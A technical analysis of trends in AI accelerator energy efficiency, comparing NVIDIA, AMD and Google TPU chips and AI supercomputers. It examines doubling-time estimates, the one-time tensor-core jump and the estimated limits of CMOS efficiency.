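A specialized chip also needs less circuitry for each operation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can complete per clock cycle. A bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. Much of the difference is circuitry for other number formats, and they assume that at least a third of the chip serves 16-bit work. The overhead is still about a factor of ten after allowing for this, and a designer can remove part of it by giving up some flexibility.

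Moving data also takes energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that one 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules (10^-15 joules), while reading one bit from external memory uses about 5,000. Chips for training large models need very fast memory and fast connections to thousands of other chips. Their power ratings have to allow for this traffic, but peak FLOP/s doesn't measure it. An inference chip with modest memory and networking can therefore have a better ratio of peak FLOP/s to rated power and still be a poor choice for training a large model.

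### Chips of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's database has grown to over 180 accelerators and was last updated on November 19, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The table below uses the makers' own specifications for a simple check of whether newer chips have kept to the 40% pace. It projects efficiency growth of 40% a year from the H100, which began shipping in late 2022, and compares the projection with AMD's two chips of June 2025. The performance ratings are for dense computation, in PFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s). AMD publishes "typical board power" instead of TDP, so the comparison between makers is approximate.

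| Chip | 16-bit tensor rating | Power rating | FLOP per joule | Value on the 40% line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 0.99 PFLOP/s | 700 W | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| AMD MI350X | 2.3 PFLOP/s | 1,000 W | 2.3 × 10^12 | 3.5 × 10^12 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 PFLOP/s | 1,400 W | 1.8 × 10^12 | 3.5 × 10^12 |

Neither AMD chip improved on the H100 by close to 40% a year. Based on AMD's specifications, efficiency grew by about 20% a year from the H100 to the MI350X and by about 9% a year from the H100 to the MI355X. NVIDIA's B200 did somewhat better, gaining 27% a year over the H100 according to EPRI. The MI350X is only slightly more efficient than the MTIA, going by the figure Rahman reported in 2024.

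Using a chip's sparse rating by mistake can give the opposite result. The launch table in Tom's Hardware lists the MI350X's 16-bit performance as 4.6 PFLOP/s, which matches AMD's sparse rating. Dividing that by 1,000 watts gives 4.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, which would put the chip well above the 40% line.

In the 2026 generation, neither AMD's MI455X nor NVIDIA's Rubin seems likely to stay on the 40% line from the H100. Their 16-bit ratings are enough to calculate how much power each could draw and still be on it. AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026 and rates it at 5 PFLOP/s for 16-bit matrix operations. To be on the line, it would have to run at about 990 watts, delivering twice the performance of the MI355X on 29% less power. At 1,480 watts, its efficiency gain over the H100 would be 26% a year. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* lists 4 PFLOP/s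 for Rubin, the successor to the B200's generation. Assuming the same launch date as the MI455X, Rubin would need to stay below about 790 watts, while the B200 already has a TDP of 1,000 watts.

These comparisons depend on the starting point. If the H100 was unusually efficient for its time, a trend line drawn through it is too high, and later chips will seem to fall below the trend. Measured from the inefficient MI355X, the MI455X could use about 1,900 watts and still show a gain of 40% a year. A handful of chips also can't replace a fit to the full database. Still, the gains since the H100 look closer to 20% or 30% a year than to 40%, at least for large general-purpose accelerators at 16 bits.

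This may be partly because chipmakers have shifted their attention to shorter number formats. The MI455X has twice the 16-bit rating of the MI355X but four times its 8-bit rating. In 2023, a 32-bit trend left out much of what chip designers were working on, and a 16-bit trend may now do the same.

AMD claims much faster progress for whole racks of equipment. *AMD says AI energy efficiency rises fourfold by 2026* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its rack-scale efficiency quadrupled between 2024 and mid-2026, or roughly doubled every year. This measure can't be compared directly with peak FLOP per watt because it includes memory, networking and software as well as the chips, and AMD used modeled figures where it had no final measurements. AMD also said the gain was more than double the historical trend for that point, which implies a trend of less than a doubling over about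 two years. That is consistent with growth of 40% a year or a little less.

### How far conventional chips can go

Ho and colleagues estimated where this trend must stop for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. They found a 50% chance that efficiency gains would end after an improvement of about 207 times over the H100.

Their model adds up two costs for each operation, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

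energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A transistor needs at least ten times that to store a bit reliably, so Ho and colleagues allowed a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. They based their minimum number of switches per operation on a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. Perhaps a tenth of these switch at any one time, which gives a minimum of 30. Their upper value of 3,000 allows for control circuits and other overhead.

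The energy used by the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage. Current chips run at about 0.7 volts, and the model allows a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts for future chips, which alone changes the wires' energy use by a factor of 36. Ho and colleagues left out leakage, the current that escapes through idle transistors, after finding that it would be negligible unless voltages became very low.

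They then drew random values from all these ranges many times over. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation would then cost 16 times as much as a 4-bit one:

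4.7 × 10^15 ÷ 16 ≈ 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit FLOP per joule

That is about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. The next table converts the estimate to years after the H100's release in late 2022, using three growth rates from the literature. The outer columns are one standard deviation from the central estimate.

| Growth in efficiency | 41 times the H100 | 207 times | 1,040 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a year | 16 years | 23 years | 30 years |
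| 40% a year | 11 years | 16 years | 21 years |
| 55% a year | 8 years | 12 years | 16 years |

At 40% a year, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit in about 2038. The pace would probably slow before then, as it did for computers generally after 2000, in which case chips would reach the limit later.

The factor of 16 between formats is somewhat doubtful, because short formats have a much smaller advantage on real chips. AMD rates the MI350X at 9.2 PFLOP/s for 4-bit operations, only four times its 16-bit rating. As a result, the chip is about 130 times below the estimated limit at 16 bits but about 510 times below it at 4 bits. Starting from this chip, improvement of 40% a year would reach the estimated limit in about 2040 at 16 bits and 2044 at 4 bits.

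The estimate covers only digital processors that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and turn the energy of each switch into heat. It excludes optical connections, computing inside memory, carbon nanotubes, and, most importantly, reversible computing, which would recover some of the energy that a transistor normally loses when it switches. Reversible computing could in principle pass the limit, but it would require a very different kind of chip. The estimate also assumes that designers optimize the processor for efficiency above all else. A company that also wants speed, as AMD did with the MI355X, would fall short of the limit.

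## NVIDIA's data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025

The fastest of the main estimates, growth of 55.4% a year at 16 bits, covers only NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues, a group based at MIT, studied these GPUs because they are by far the most widely used chips for AI. The estimate depends heavily on how the group handled the arrival of tensor cores in 2017.

### How the group chose its chips

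The dataset has 102 boards, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. A board with two dies counts as one GPU. For the newest chips, NVIDIA publishes specifications for servers with eight GPUs, so the group calculated the values for a single GPU from those.

The TDPs of these boards rose slowly, and release date explains only 16% of their variation. A standard plug-in card can draw no more than about 300 watts without special cabling, and 60 of the 102 boards have TDPs between 200 and 300 watts. Efficiency across the whole dataset therefore improved mostly because performance increased.

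The group also analyzed a subset of 18 top performers, one for each year from 2007 to 2025 except one. It ranked the chips by their average peak FLOP/s at 16, 32 and 64 bits. In practice, the shorter formats determine the ranking. The H100, for example, reaches about 990 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 500 at 32 bits and 67 at 64 bits, so its 64-bit rating makes up only 4% of the total.

The subset also included only chips with a known release price, a criterion unrelated to efficiency. As a result, the 2023 entry is the card version of the H100, the H100 NVL, rather than the less efficient server-module version, which would otherwise have been the top performer. Using the server module instead would lengthen the 16-bit doubling time by only about 0.02 years.

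Efficiency doesn't affect the ranking, so a year's top performer may not be its most efficient chip. The most efficient of the 102 boards performs 2.50 × 10^12 dense 16-bit FLOP per joule. It is probably the B100, a slower relative of the B200. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* lists the B100 at 3.5 PFLOP/s for dense 8-bit work. 16-bit performance is usually half of that, which at the B100's 700 watts is exactly 2.50 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. For 2024, the subset instead includes the faster B200, at 2.25 × 10^12.

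### Pooling tensor cores with ordinary cores

For each number format, Del Sozzo and colleagues use the rating of a chip's tensor cores if those cores support the format, and the rating of its ordinary cores otherwise. The 16-bit series therefore switches to tensor cores in 2017, and the 32-bit series in 2020. They never add the two ratings, because a chip can't deliver both at once.

The 16-bit series uses the 32-bit rating for chips from before 2016. Those chips had no 16-bit hardware and could handle the format only through software, so the 32-bit rating is a reasonable estimate of the performance a programmer could get. But the series therefore begins with 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores and ends with 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. The group estimates that 16-bit hardware and tensor cores together raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold.

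Epoch AI tracks the two kinds of core separately, with "tensor-FP16" as its own format, so none of its series includes the switch from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that 16-bit performance grew by 62% a year in their full dataset and by 36% in Epoch AI's. At 32 bits, the rates were 51% and 28%.

They give two reasons for the gap. Epoch AI's 170 devices include many that few people use, and Epoch AI doesn't pool tensor cores with ordinary cores. They don't estimate how much each contributes. At 16 bits, pooling could plausibly account for nearly all of the gap, because a ninefold jump halfway through the period would be enough to raise a fitted rate from 36% to 62%.

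### Growth in efficiency by number format

The next table shows how fast efficiency grew for each format. The 55.4% figure and the doubling times of 1.57, 1.39 and 5.19 years come from the group, and the rest are calculated from its growth rates for performance and TDP.

| Ratings | Top performers | All data-center GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 55.4% a year (1.57 years) | 55% (1.6 years) |
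| 16-bit, sparse | | 65% (1.39 years) |
| 32-bit, dense | 45% (1.9 years) | 45% (1.9 years) |
| 32-bit, sparse | | 54% (1.6 years) |
| 64-bit, chips with many 64-bit cores | about 28% (2.8 years) | about 34% (2.4 years) |
| 64-bit, chips with few 64-bit cores | | 14% (5.19 years) |

The doubling times in this one study of one company's products range from 1.39 to 5.19 years, a wider spread than among the main published estimates. Almost all of the variation comes from the number format and the type of rating. At 16 and 32 bits, fitting the trend line to the top performers instead of all the chips hardly changes the doubling time.

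The sparse results are the least useful for most purposes. NVIDIA's tensor cores have supported sparse data since 2020, so a sparse series doubles the ratings only from that year on. This adds another one-time gain late in the series, and many programs can't use it.

NVIDIA builds its GPUs from repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors, and the number of 64-bit cores per block varies widely. One chip design from 2020 has 32, and another from the same generation has two. For 64-bit arithmetic, the group therefore had to separate chips with at least eight of these cores per block from chips with fewer. Those with fewer mostly share their designs with desktop and workstation cards, where 64-bit arithmetic has low priority, and they improved by only 14% a year.

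This split also removes the B300, NVIDIA's top chip of 2025, from the 64-bit trend for top performers, which makes the trend look better than it is. NVIDIA rates eight B200s at 296 TFLOP/s for 64-bit work and eight B300s at 10, or 37 TFLOP/s per B200 and about 1.25 per B300. The earlier H100 had reached 67. At 1,100 watts, the B300 performs about 1.1 billion 64-bit FLOP per joule, about half the lowest value among the 12 chips in the group's 64-bit series for top performers, which is about 2.2 billion.

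### From the C870 to the B300

The C870 was an add-in card for computing, closely related to the GeForce 8800 graphics card. NVIDIA (2008) lists 128 cores at 1.35 GHz and a power of 170.9 watts. With two operations per core in each clock tick, its efficiency was

128 × 1.35 × 10^9 × 2 ÷ 170.9 W ≈ 2.0 × 10^9 FLOP per joule

The B300 has a dense 16-bit rating of 2.25 PFLOP/s. Del Sozzo and colleagues put its TDP at 1,100 watts:

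2.25 × 10^15 ÷ 1,100 W ≈ 2.05 × 10^12 FLOP per joule

Efficiency therefore rose about a thousandfold in 18 years, which is equivalent to growth of 47% a year, or a doubling every 1.8 years. The trend fitted to the same series is faster, at 55.4% a year, or a doubling every 1.57 years. Growth at that rate over all 18 years would have raised efficiency about 2,800-fold.

Some of the gap comes from the choice of endpoints. Stopping at the B200 in 2024 shortens the endpoint doubling time from 1.8 to 1.7 years. The C870's performance, at the other end, is also uncertain. According to The Register's *Nvidia's Tesla C870* (2007), NVIDIA claimed 518 billion operations per second for the chip, which is exactly what three operations per core per clock cycle would give. Using that figure lengthens the endpoint doubling time from 1.8 to 1.9 years. The fitted doubling time would change by only about 0.02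 years, because the C870 is one of 18 points.

The larger reason is the jump around 2017. The table below lists some of the chips along the way. For the C2075, NVIDIA (2011) gives 1.03 TFLOP/s at 32 bits and 225 watts. The P100 and A100 values are those from *To Store or To Regenerate?*

| Chip | Year | Dense 16-bit FLOP per joule | Growth since the chip above |
|---|---|---|---|
| C870 | 2007 | 2.0 × 10^9 | |
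| C2075 | 2011 | 4.6 × 10^9 | 23% a year |
| P100 | 2016 | 7.1 × 10^10 | 73% a year |
| A100 | 2020 | 7.8 × 10^11 | 82% a year |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 35% a year |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 × 10^12 | 26% a year |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.05 × 10^12 | −9% |

Growth was slow at first, very fast in the middle, and slow again at the end. A least-squares line through such a series is steeper than a line from the first point to the last, because the jump in the middle leaves the earlier half of the points low and the later half high, and the fitted line tilts to pass through both groups.

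For a series with one chip a year from 2007 to 2025, the size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose log efficiency grows by g every year and also jumps once by J, between 2016 and 2017. The two methods then give these slopes:

first and last chip: g + J ÷ 18

least squares: g + J ÷ 12.7

The first method spreads the jump over 18 years, while the second effectively spreads it over fewer than 13. If the jump was tenfold, as the group's estimate for performance suggests, J is ln 10, or 2.30. Apart from the jump, efficiency must then have grown by about 29% a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.256, to get from the C870 to the B300. The fitted slope is 0.256 + 2.30 ÷ 12.7 ≈ 0.438, or growth of 55% a year.

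| Method | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tenfold jump | 29% | 2.7 years |
| First and last chip | 47% | 1.8 years |
| Least-squares line | 55% | 1.6 years |

The close match with the published 55.4% is partly coincidence, because the real chips didn't improve by a steady 29% a year outside the jump. Even if 16-bit hardware doubled the P100's rating, the rest of the gain from the C2075 to the P100 was still about 50% a year, well above the pace since 2020. But in the model, ordinary growth of around 29% a year and a single tenfold jump are enough to produce both the 1.8 years and the 1.57. Epoch AI found similar growth at 32 bits without tensor cores, at 26% a year for machine learning chips and 29% for GPUs in general.

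The good fit of the published trend is not evidence against a jump, because almost any upward line explains most of the variation in a quantity that rises a thousandfold. The line for the top performers has an R² of 0.96, so it explains 96% of the variation in log efficiency. In the simple model, which has a tenfold jump built in, R² is still 0.95.

The timing of the jump also explains part of the difference between the 16-bit and 32-bit trends. Both series start at the C870's 32-bit rating and end only a factor of two apart, which amounts to about 4% a year over 18 years, but the fitted rates differ by about ten percentage points. Tensor cores entered the 32-bit series three years later than the 16-bit series, and a jump nearer the end of a series raises the slope of the fitted line less.

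### No 16-bit gain in the newest chip

The B300 is less efficient at 16 bits than its predecessor, the B200. NVIDIA rates a server with eight of either GPU at 36 PFLOP/s for sparse computation, which is equivalent to 2.25 PFLOP/s per GPU for dense computation. The TDP rose from 1,000 to 1,100 watts, so FLOP per joule fell by 9%. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* gives 1,200 watts for the B300, which would make the fall 17%.

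NVIDIA instead raised dense 4-bit performance by 50%, from 9 to 13.5 PFLOP/s per GPU, and memory by the same proportion. Efficiency at 4 bits rose by 36% despite the higher TDP. The 8-bit floating-point rating stayed the same, and the 8-bit integer rating fell by about 96%. The chip is therefore better for running trained models at 4 bits, although a series that tracks 16-bit efficiency shows a decline.

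One bad year would mean little in an 18-year trend, particularly since the B300 is a revision of the B200 and not a new generation. But the B300, the top performer of 2025, was no more efficient at 16 bits than the subset's entry for 2023, the H100 NVL, which performed about 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. This comparison overstates the stagnation, because the NVL is a low-power version of its generation and the B300 is not. From the A100 in 2020, efficiency grew by about 30% a year to the B200 and 21% a year to the B300, both well below 55%.

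### Whether the jump belongs in the trend

Del Sozzo and colleagues defend pooling tensor cores with ordinary cores by arguing that the two compete for space on a chip. Their example is the B300, in which NVIDIA gave up 64-bit cores. The example fits poorly because the B300's tensor performance improved at 4 bits but not at 16 or 32, and the group doesn't analyze formats shorter than 16 bits. They left these out because performance usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so the 16-bit trend would represent the others, but they note that the B300 breaks this pattern at 4 bits. Pooling the two kinds of core within each format doesn't capture a trade between formats. Pooling across formats would, but the group rejects that when it criticizes Huang's law, NVIDIA's measure of its own progress, which shows much faster improvement.

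The practical case for pooling is stronger, because someone who trains a neural network needs the matrix multiplications done and doesn't care which circuits do them. The energy needed for each operation fell by a large factor when tensor cores arrived, so the pooled series is the right one for a history of how much computation buyers could get from a joule.

The 55% includes a one-time gain from adding tensor cores, so it should not be read as a pace that chips keep up from year to year. AMD made the same change later. In 2017, NVIDIA's top chip had 5.1 times the 16-bit performance of AMD's, which had no matrix units. AMD introduced its own in 2020, and by 2025 its top chip was 12% faster than NVIDIA's at 16 bits, though with a 27% higher TDP.

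The 29% looks too low as a long-run average because progress in chips has come in steps. Extrapolating from ordinary cores in 2015 would have missed the largest gain of the period, and something equally unexpected may come next. There may be room for another step, as Ho and colleagues estimated that the H100 still has about ten times as much circuitry per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs. But removing the extra circuitry would make the chip less flexible, and a forecast of 55% a year requires another jump on the scale of the one in 2017 within the next two decades. For the next few years, the gains since 2020 are probably a better guide.

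### Doubts about the years ahead

Del Sozzo and colleagues are also "doubtful" that the rates will last, because many of the improvements came from short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns. Their two examples are shorter number formats and GPUs with more than one die.

A 16-bit series includes the efficiency gain from 2016, when 16-bit hardware replaced 32-bit arithmetic, but any further gain from 8-bit or 4-bit formats will appear only in other series.

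The effect of multiple dies on efficiency is less clear. Putting two identical dies in one package roughly doubles both performance and power, so by itself it raises FLOP/s more than FLOP per watt. But a maker can use the extra silicon to run each die at lower power. The H100 has one die and performs 0.99 PFLOP/s at 700 watts. The B200 has two, and each performs about 1.13 PFLOP/s at 500 watts, including its share of the power for memory. Performance per die rose by only 14%, while power per die fell by 29%, so most of the gain in efficiency came from the fall in power. NVIDIA could repeat this with three or four dies, but each added die would make the GPU more expensive and the package harder to build and cool.

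## Google's TPUs and the largest AI supercomputers

NVIDIA's 16-bit trend includes a large one-time gain from tensor cores. Google's training chips are a useful comparison because they had equivalent units from the start. The first of them, TPU v2, which Google deployed in 2017, had two matrix multiply units, each a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors all work at Google, compares the five TPU generations that Google has built for training, up to Ironwood in 2025. It leaves out Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, because Google focused that chip on inference.

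### Five generations of training chips

Google connects its TPUs into supercomputers called pods, which have grown from 256 chips for v2 to 9,216 for Ironwood. Jouppi and colleagues divide a pod's peak performance by its TDP and give the result relative to v2. The growth rates and the last row of this table follow from their figures.

| Chip | Year | Format of the rating | Peak TFLOP/s per chip | Efficiency relative to v2 | Growth since the previous generation |
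|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 16-bit | 46 | 1 | |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 16-bit | 123 | 1.8 | 80% a year |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 16-bit | 275 | 4.9 | 40% a year |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 16-bit and 8-bit | 459 | 5.2 | 3% a year |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 8-bit | 4,614 | 29.3 | 137% a year |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 16-bit | 2,307 | 14.7 | 68% a year |

Jouppi and colleagues describe the series as 8-bit performance, but only Ironwood gains anything from that. They list no 8-bit ratings for v2, v3 and v4, and v5p has the same rating at 8 bits as at 16. According to Google's *Ironwood* (2025), the launch announcement, v5p only emulates 8-bit arithmetic, while Ironwood supports it directly, at twice its 16-bit speed. The headline gain of about 30 times therefore compares 16-bit arithmetic in 2017 with 8-bit arithmetic in 2025. At 16 bits throughout, the gain is half as large:

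8 years × ln 2 ÷ ln 29.3 ≈ 1.6 years

8 years × ln 2 ÷ ln 14.65 ≈ 2.1 years

A least-squares line through all five chips gives slower growth, but the format matters about as much:

| Rating used for Ironwood | First and last chip | Least-squares line |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.6 years (53% a year) | 1.9 years (44% a year) |
| 16-bit | 2.1 years (40% a year) | 2.3 years (35% a year) |

Changing the format of one of the five chips moves the doubling time by about five months with either method. The fitted line is flatter than the line between the endpoints because the largest gain came in the last step. For NVIDIA's chips, the fitted line is the steeper of the two.

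The 8-bit version fairly describes what a customer could get from a joule if the customer's model works with 8-bit numbers. The bottom row is the right one to compare with other 16-bit trends. Its 40% a year equals Epoch AI's rate for leading chips, but five data points are too few to confirm that rate. The 90% confidence interval for the fitted 16-bit growth is about 23% to 48% a year.

The starting date is also debatable. In its announcement, Google dates v2, its first Cloud TPU, to 2018. Counting from that year shortens the 16-bit doubling time between the first and last chips from 2.1 to 1.8 years.

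The gains were very uneven. From v4 to v5p, peak performance per chip rose by 67%, but TDP per chip, which is the pod's TDP divided by the number of chips, rose by about 50%. Google also tripled the memory capacity, more than doubled the memory bandwidth and doubled the speed of each link between chips. These changes use power without raising peak FLOP/s, which may be why efficiency improved so little. Ironwood then delivered five times v5p's 16-bit performance for about 1.8 times the power. Overall, 16-bit efficiency grew by 31% a year from v4 to Ironwood, very close to the 30% a year from NVIDIA's A100 to its B200.

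Absolute efficiency looks similar too. Google says a full Ironwood pod draws nearly 10 MW, which works out to about 2.1 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP per joule, between the values for NVIDIA's B300 and B200. Google doesn't say whether the 10 MW includes host computers and cooling, so the Ironwood chip itself could be somewhat more efficient.

Leaving out Trillium makes Ironwood's jump in efficiency look more sudden than it was. Google rates Ironwood as twice as efficient as Trillium, apparently also measured by peak 8-bit performance per watt of TDP. Jouppi and colleagues say Ironwood added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. If Trillium ran 8-bit numbers no faster than 16-bit ones, the entire twofold gain came from the 8-bit format, and Trillium had already reached Ironwood's 16-bit efficiency in 2024.

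### Peak ratings and production work

Jouppi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison uses peak performance and TDP, not the performance and power of machines in use. One of them, David Patterson, had joined Amin Vahdat and Xiaoyu Ma in 2024 in recommending measurements of machines in use. They proposed comparing a workload's average power with its goodput, the rate at which a machine makes useful progress. A system that spends a tenth of its time recovering from failures has a goodput of 90% of its normal speed. Goodput was 93% when Google trained Gemini 2.5 on v5p pods.

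They also report that performance per watt now matters more than performance per total cost of ownership (the cost of buying and running the equipment), because electricity for new data centers has become hard to secure. If a site can draw only 100 MW, its total output is 100 MW times its performance per watt, so a cheaper but less efficient chip would lower that output.

In *AI infrastructure efficiency*, Huang and Patterson (2026) sampled a month of power readings from Google's entire TPU fleet and estimated the greenhouse gas emissions per operation actually performed on the three latest training generations. Running the machines emitted 793 grams of CO2 equivalent per 10^18 operations on v4, 712 on v5p and 195 on Ironwood, before any credit for purchases of carbon-free energy. Because the estimates use one carbon intensity for the whole fleet, the ratios between these figures also show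 how much operations per joule improved.

| Step | Rated, 16-bit | Rated, 8-bit for Ironwood | In production, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4 to v5p | 1.06 times | 1.06 times | 1.11 times |
| v5p to Ironwood | 2.8 times | 5.6 times | 3.65 times |

From v4 to Ironwood, efficiency in production grew by 42% a year, compared with 31% for the 16-bit ratings and 56% for the mixed ones. So peak ratings, at least at 16 bits, don't seem to have exaggerated progress here.

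One likely reason is that power use rose less than TDP. Huang and Patterson found that an Ironwood chip performs about five times as many useful operations per second as a v5p, in line with the 16-bit peaks. If efficiency improved 3.65 times, power per chip rose by about 37%, while TDP per chip rose by almost 80%. Ironwood may run further below its TDP than the v5p does, or the power used by host computers and cooling, which the production figures include, may have grown more slowly than the power used by the chips. 8-bit work may also account for some of the gain. Huang and Patterson label the fivefold comparison as 16-bit, but they also credit 8-bit arithmetic with part of the improvement in emissions.

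Figures measured in production can change without new hardware. Emissions per operation on the v5e, a smaller TPU, fell by 43% between October 2024 and January 2026 as Google raised the chip's average utilization by 72%. A chip a few years into service may have better software and higher utilization than it did at launch, so comparing generations in a single month differs from following the newest chip from year to year.

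### The eighth generation

Google announced two successors to Ironwood in April 2026, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips deliver up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. If they achieve the full doubling, performance per watt in the mixed-format series has risen to about 59 times that of TPU v2 in nine years, a doubling every 1.5 years.

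The number format may again account for much of this. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, list a peak of 12.6 PFLOP/s for the 8t at 4 bits, a format new to Google's training chips. A pod has 9,600 of these chips:

9,600 × 12.6 × 10^15 ≈ 121 × 10^18 FLOP/s

Vahdat gives this figure as the pod's performance, so when he claims nearly three times the performance of an Ironwood pod, he is comparing 4-bit arithmetic with 8-bit. If the 8t is half as fast at 8 bits, its pod is only about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood's at that precision.

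Neither post gives the number format behind the efficiency claim. If the claim also compares 4 bits with 8, efficiency at a fixed format may not have improved at all, and the doubling time since 2017 becomes 2.3 years. If the chips are twice as efficient at a fixed format, the doubling time becomes 1.8 years. The gain could be smaller in either case, because the claim is worded as "up to".

*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced Google's two newest eighth-generation systems in November. According to Google's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, the 8i Max has double the compute of the 8i and significantly more computing power per watt, but the page gives no number for the efficiency improvement.

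### AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025

Besides its chips, a data center has to power host processors, network switches, storage and cooling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated the efficiency of whole installations, using data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each system had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time it began operating. The paper fitted its trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when they began operating.

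They divided each system's peak FLOP/s by its peak power. Owners had reported the power of only about 15% of the systems in the dataset, so for the rest the group estimated it:

power = chip TDP × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers the other computing equipment. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the power of the whole data center divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. For Colossus, the system of about 200,000 NVIDIA chips that Elon Musk's company xAI had built by March 2025, the formula gives

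700 W × 200,000 × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 MW

With a peak of 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s, Colossus can perform about 6.3 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, less than half as many as an H100 on its own. The formula implies that chips use about 45% of the power, close to Epoch AI's later estimate that GPUs account for about 40% of power use in AI data centers.

Pilz and colleagues found that efficiency grew 1.34 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. That is a doubling every 2.4 years, with an interval of 1.9 to 3.1 years. As with TPUs, the rate depends on the format:

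| Systems and ratings | Growth in efficiency | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Leading systems, 16-bit | 34% a year | 2.4 years |
| Leading systems, 8-bit, from July 2021 | 26% a year | 3.0 years |
| Leading systems, fastest of 8, 16 and 32 bits | 51% a year | 1.7 years |
| Leading company-owned systems, 16-bit | 27% a year | 2.9 years |

The 51% figure involves the same kind of comparison as rating Ironwood at 8 bits. It uses 8-bit speed for systems with newer chips and 16-bit speed for older ones.

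Efficiency grew much more slowly between the record holders, by only about 15% a year from Summit to Colossus. Summit, a US government machine that led the field in January 2019, could perform 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 13 MW, or 2.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. It is not among the 57 systems because it started up before 2019, and two machines are a poor basis for a trend. The power figures for individual systems may also not be very comparable. Summit's 13 MW comes to just 470 watts for each of its 27,648 GPUs, including all other equipment, while the estimate for Colossus comes to nearly 1,600 watts per chip.

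### More efficient chips and growing power needs

Pilz and colleagues attribute almost all of the efficiency gain to the adoption of better chips. They estimate that PUE fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025, which by itself would raise efficiency by less than 2% a year. That leaves about 32% a year for the hardware.

This finding partly follows from the method. The formula uses the same factor of 2.03 for every system, so it cannot capture servers and switches becoming more efficient relative to the chips they support. The group acknowledges this. In the estimated systems, only the chips and the assumed PUE can change the result, and PUE had little room to improve because its minimum is 1. The conclusion is probably right, because peak performance per chip rose so much, but the data are not an independent test of it. The estimates correlate closely with the reported figures, at 0.97, but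 the systems range from under a megawatt to hundreds of megawatts, so the correlation could be this high even with sizable errors in the overhead of each one.

Meanwhile, the power needs of the leading systems roughly doubled every year. The growth rates fit together as follows:

growth in power = growth in performance ÷ growth in efficiency ≈ 2.54 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 1.9

Performance grew so quickly because owners installed 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Efficiency gains limited the rise in power per chip to about 20% a year, so most of the growth in total power came from the added chips.

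If the trends continue, the leading system of 2030 will need about 9 GW, according to Pilz and colleagues. At the efficiency of Colossus, the same machine would need more than 30 GW. Growth in power has not slowed since their study. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for computing power capacity at a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth by a factor of about 2.3 a year.

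### From the newest chip to the installed machine

An installed system can be less efficient than the newest chips simply because its owner ordered the hardware a year or more before switching it on. This doesn't necessarily change the growth rate. Suppose new chips improve by 40% a year and every system uses chips that are one year old. Installed systems will always have 71% of the efficiency of the newest chips, but they will improve at the same 40%. The rates differ only if the delay changes. Over six years, the effect would be:

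| Delay at the start | Delay at the end | Growth in installed efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 40% a year |
| 1 year | 2 years | 32% a year |
| 2 years | 1 year | 48% a year |

In the second row, buyers get only five years of chip progress in six years, so growth is 1.4^(5/6), or about 1.32 times a year. This is close to the figure Pilz and colleagues found, but longer delays probably don't explain their result, since the delay seems, if anything, to have shortened. The A100 came out in 2020 and was the most common chip in their dataset by 2023. The H100 began shipping in late 2022 and made up more than half of total performance by July 2024.

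The mix of chips can hold back the average even when buyers move quickly. Suppose half of a fleet's performance comes from A100s, at 0.78 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, and half from H100s, at 1.4 × 10^12. The fleet's efficiency is its total FLOP/s divided by its total watts:

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.78 + 0.5 ÷ 1.4) ≈ 1.0, in units of 10^12 FLOP per joule

The newer chip is 80% more efficient than the A100, but the fleet is only 28% more efficient than one made up entirely of A100s, because A100s use almost two-thirds of the fleet's power.

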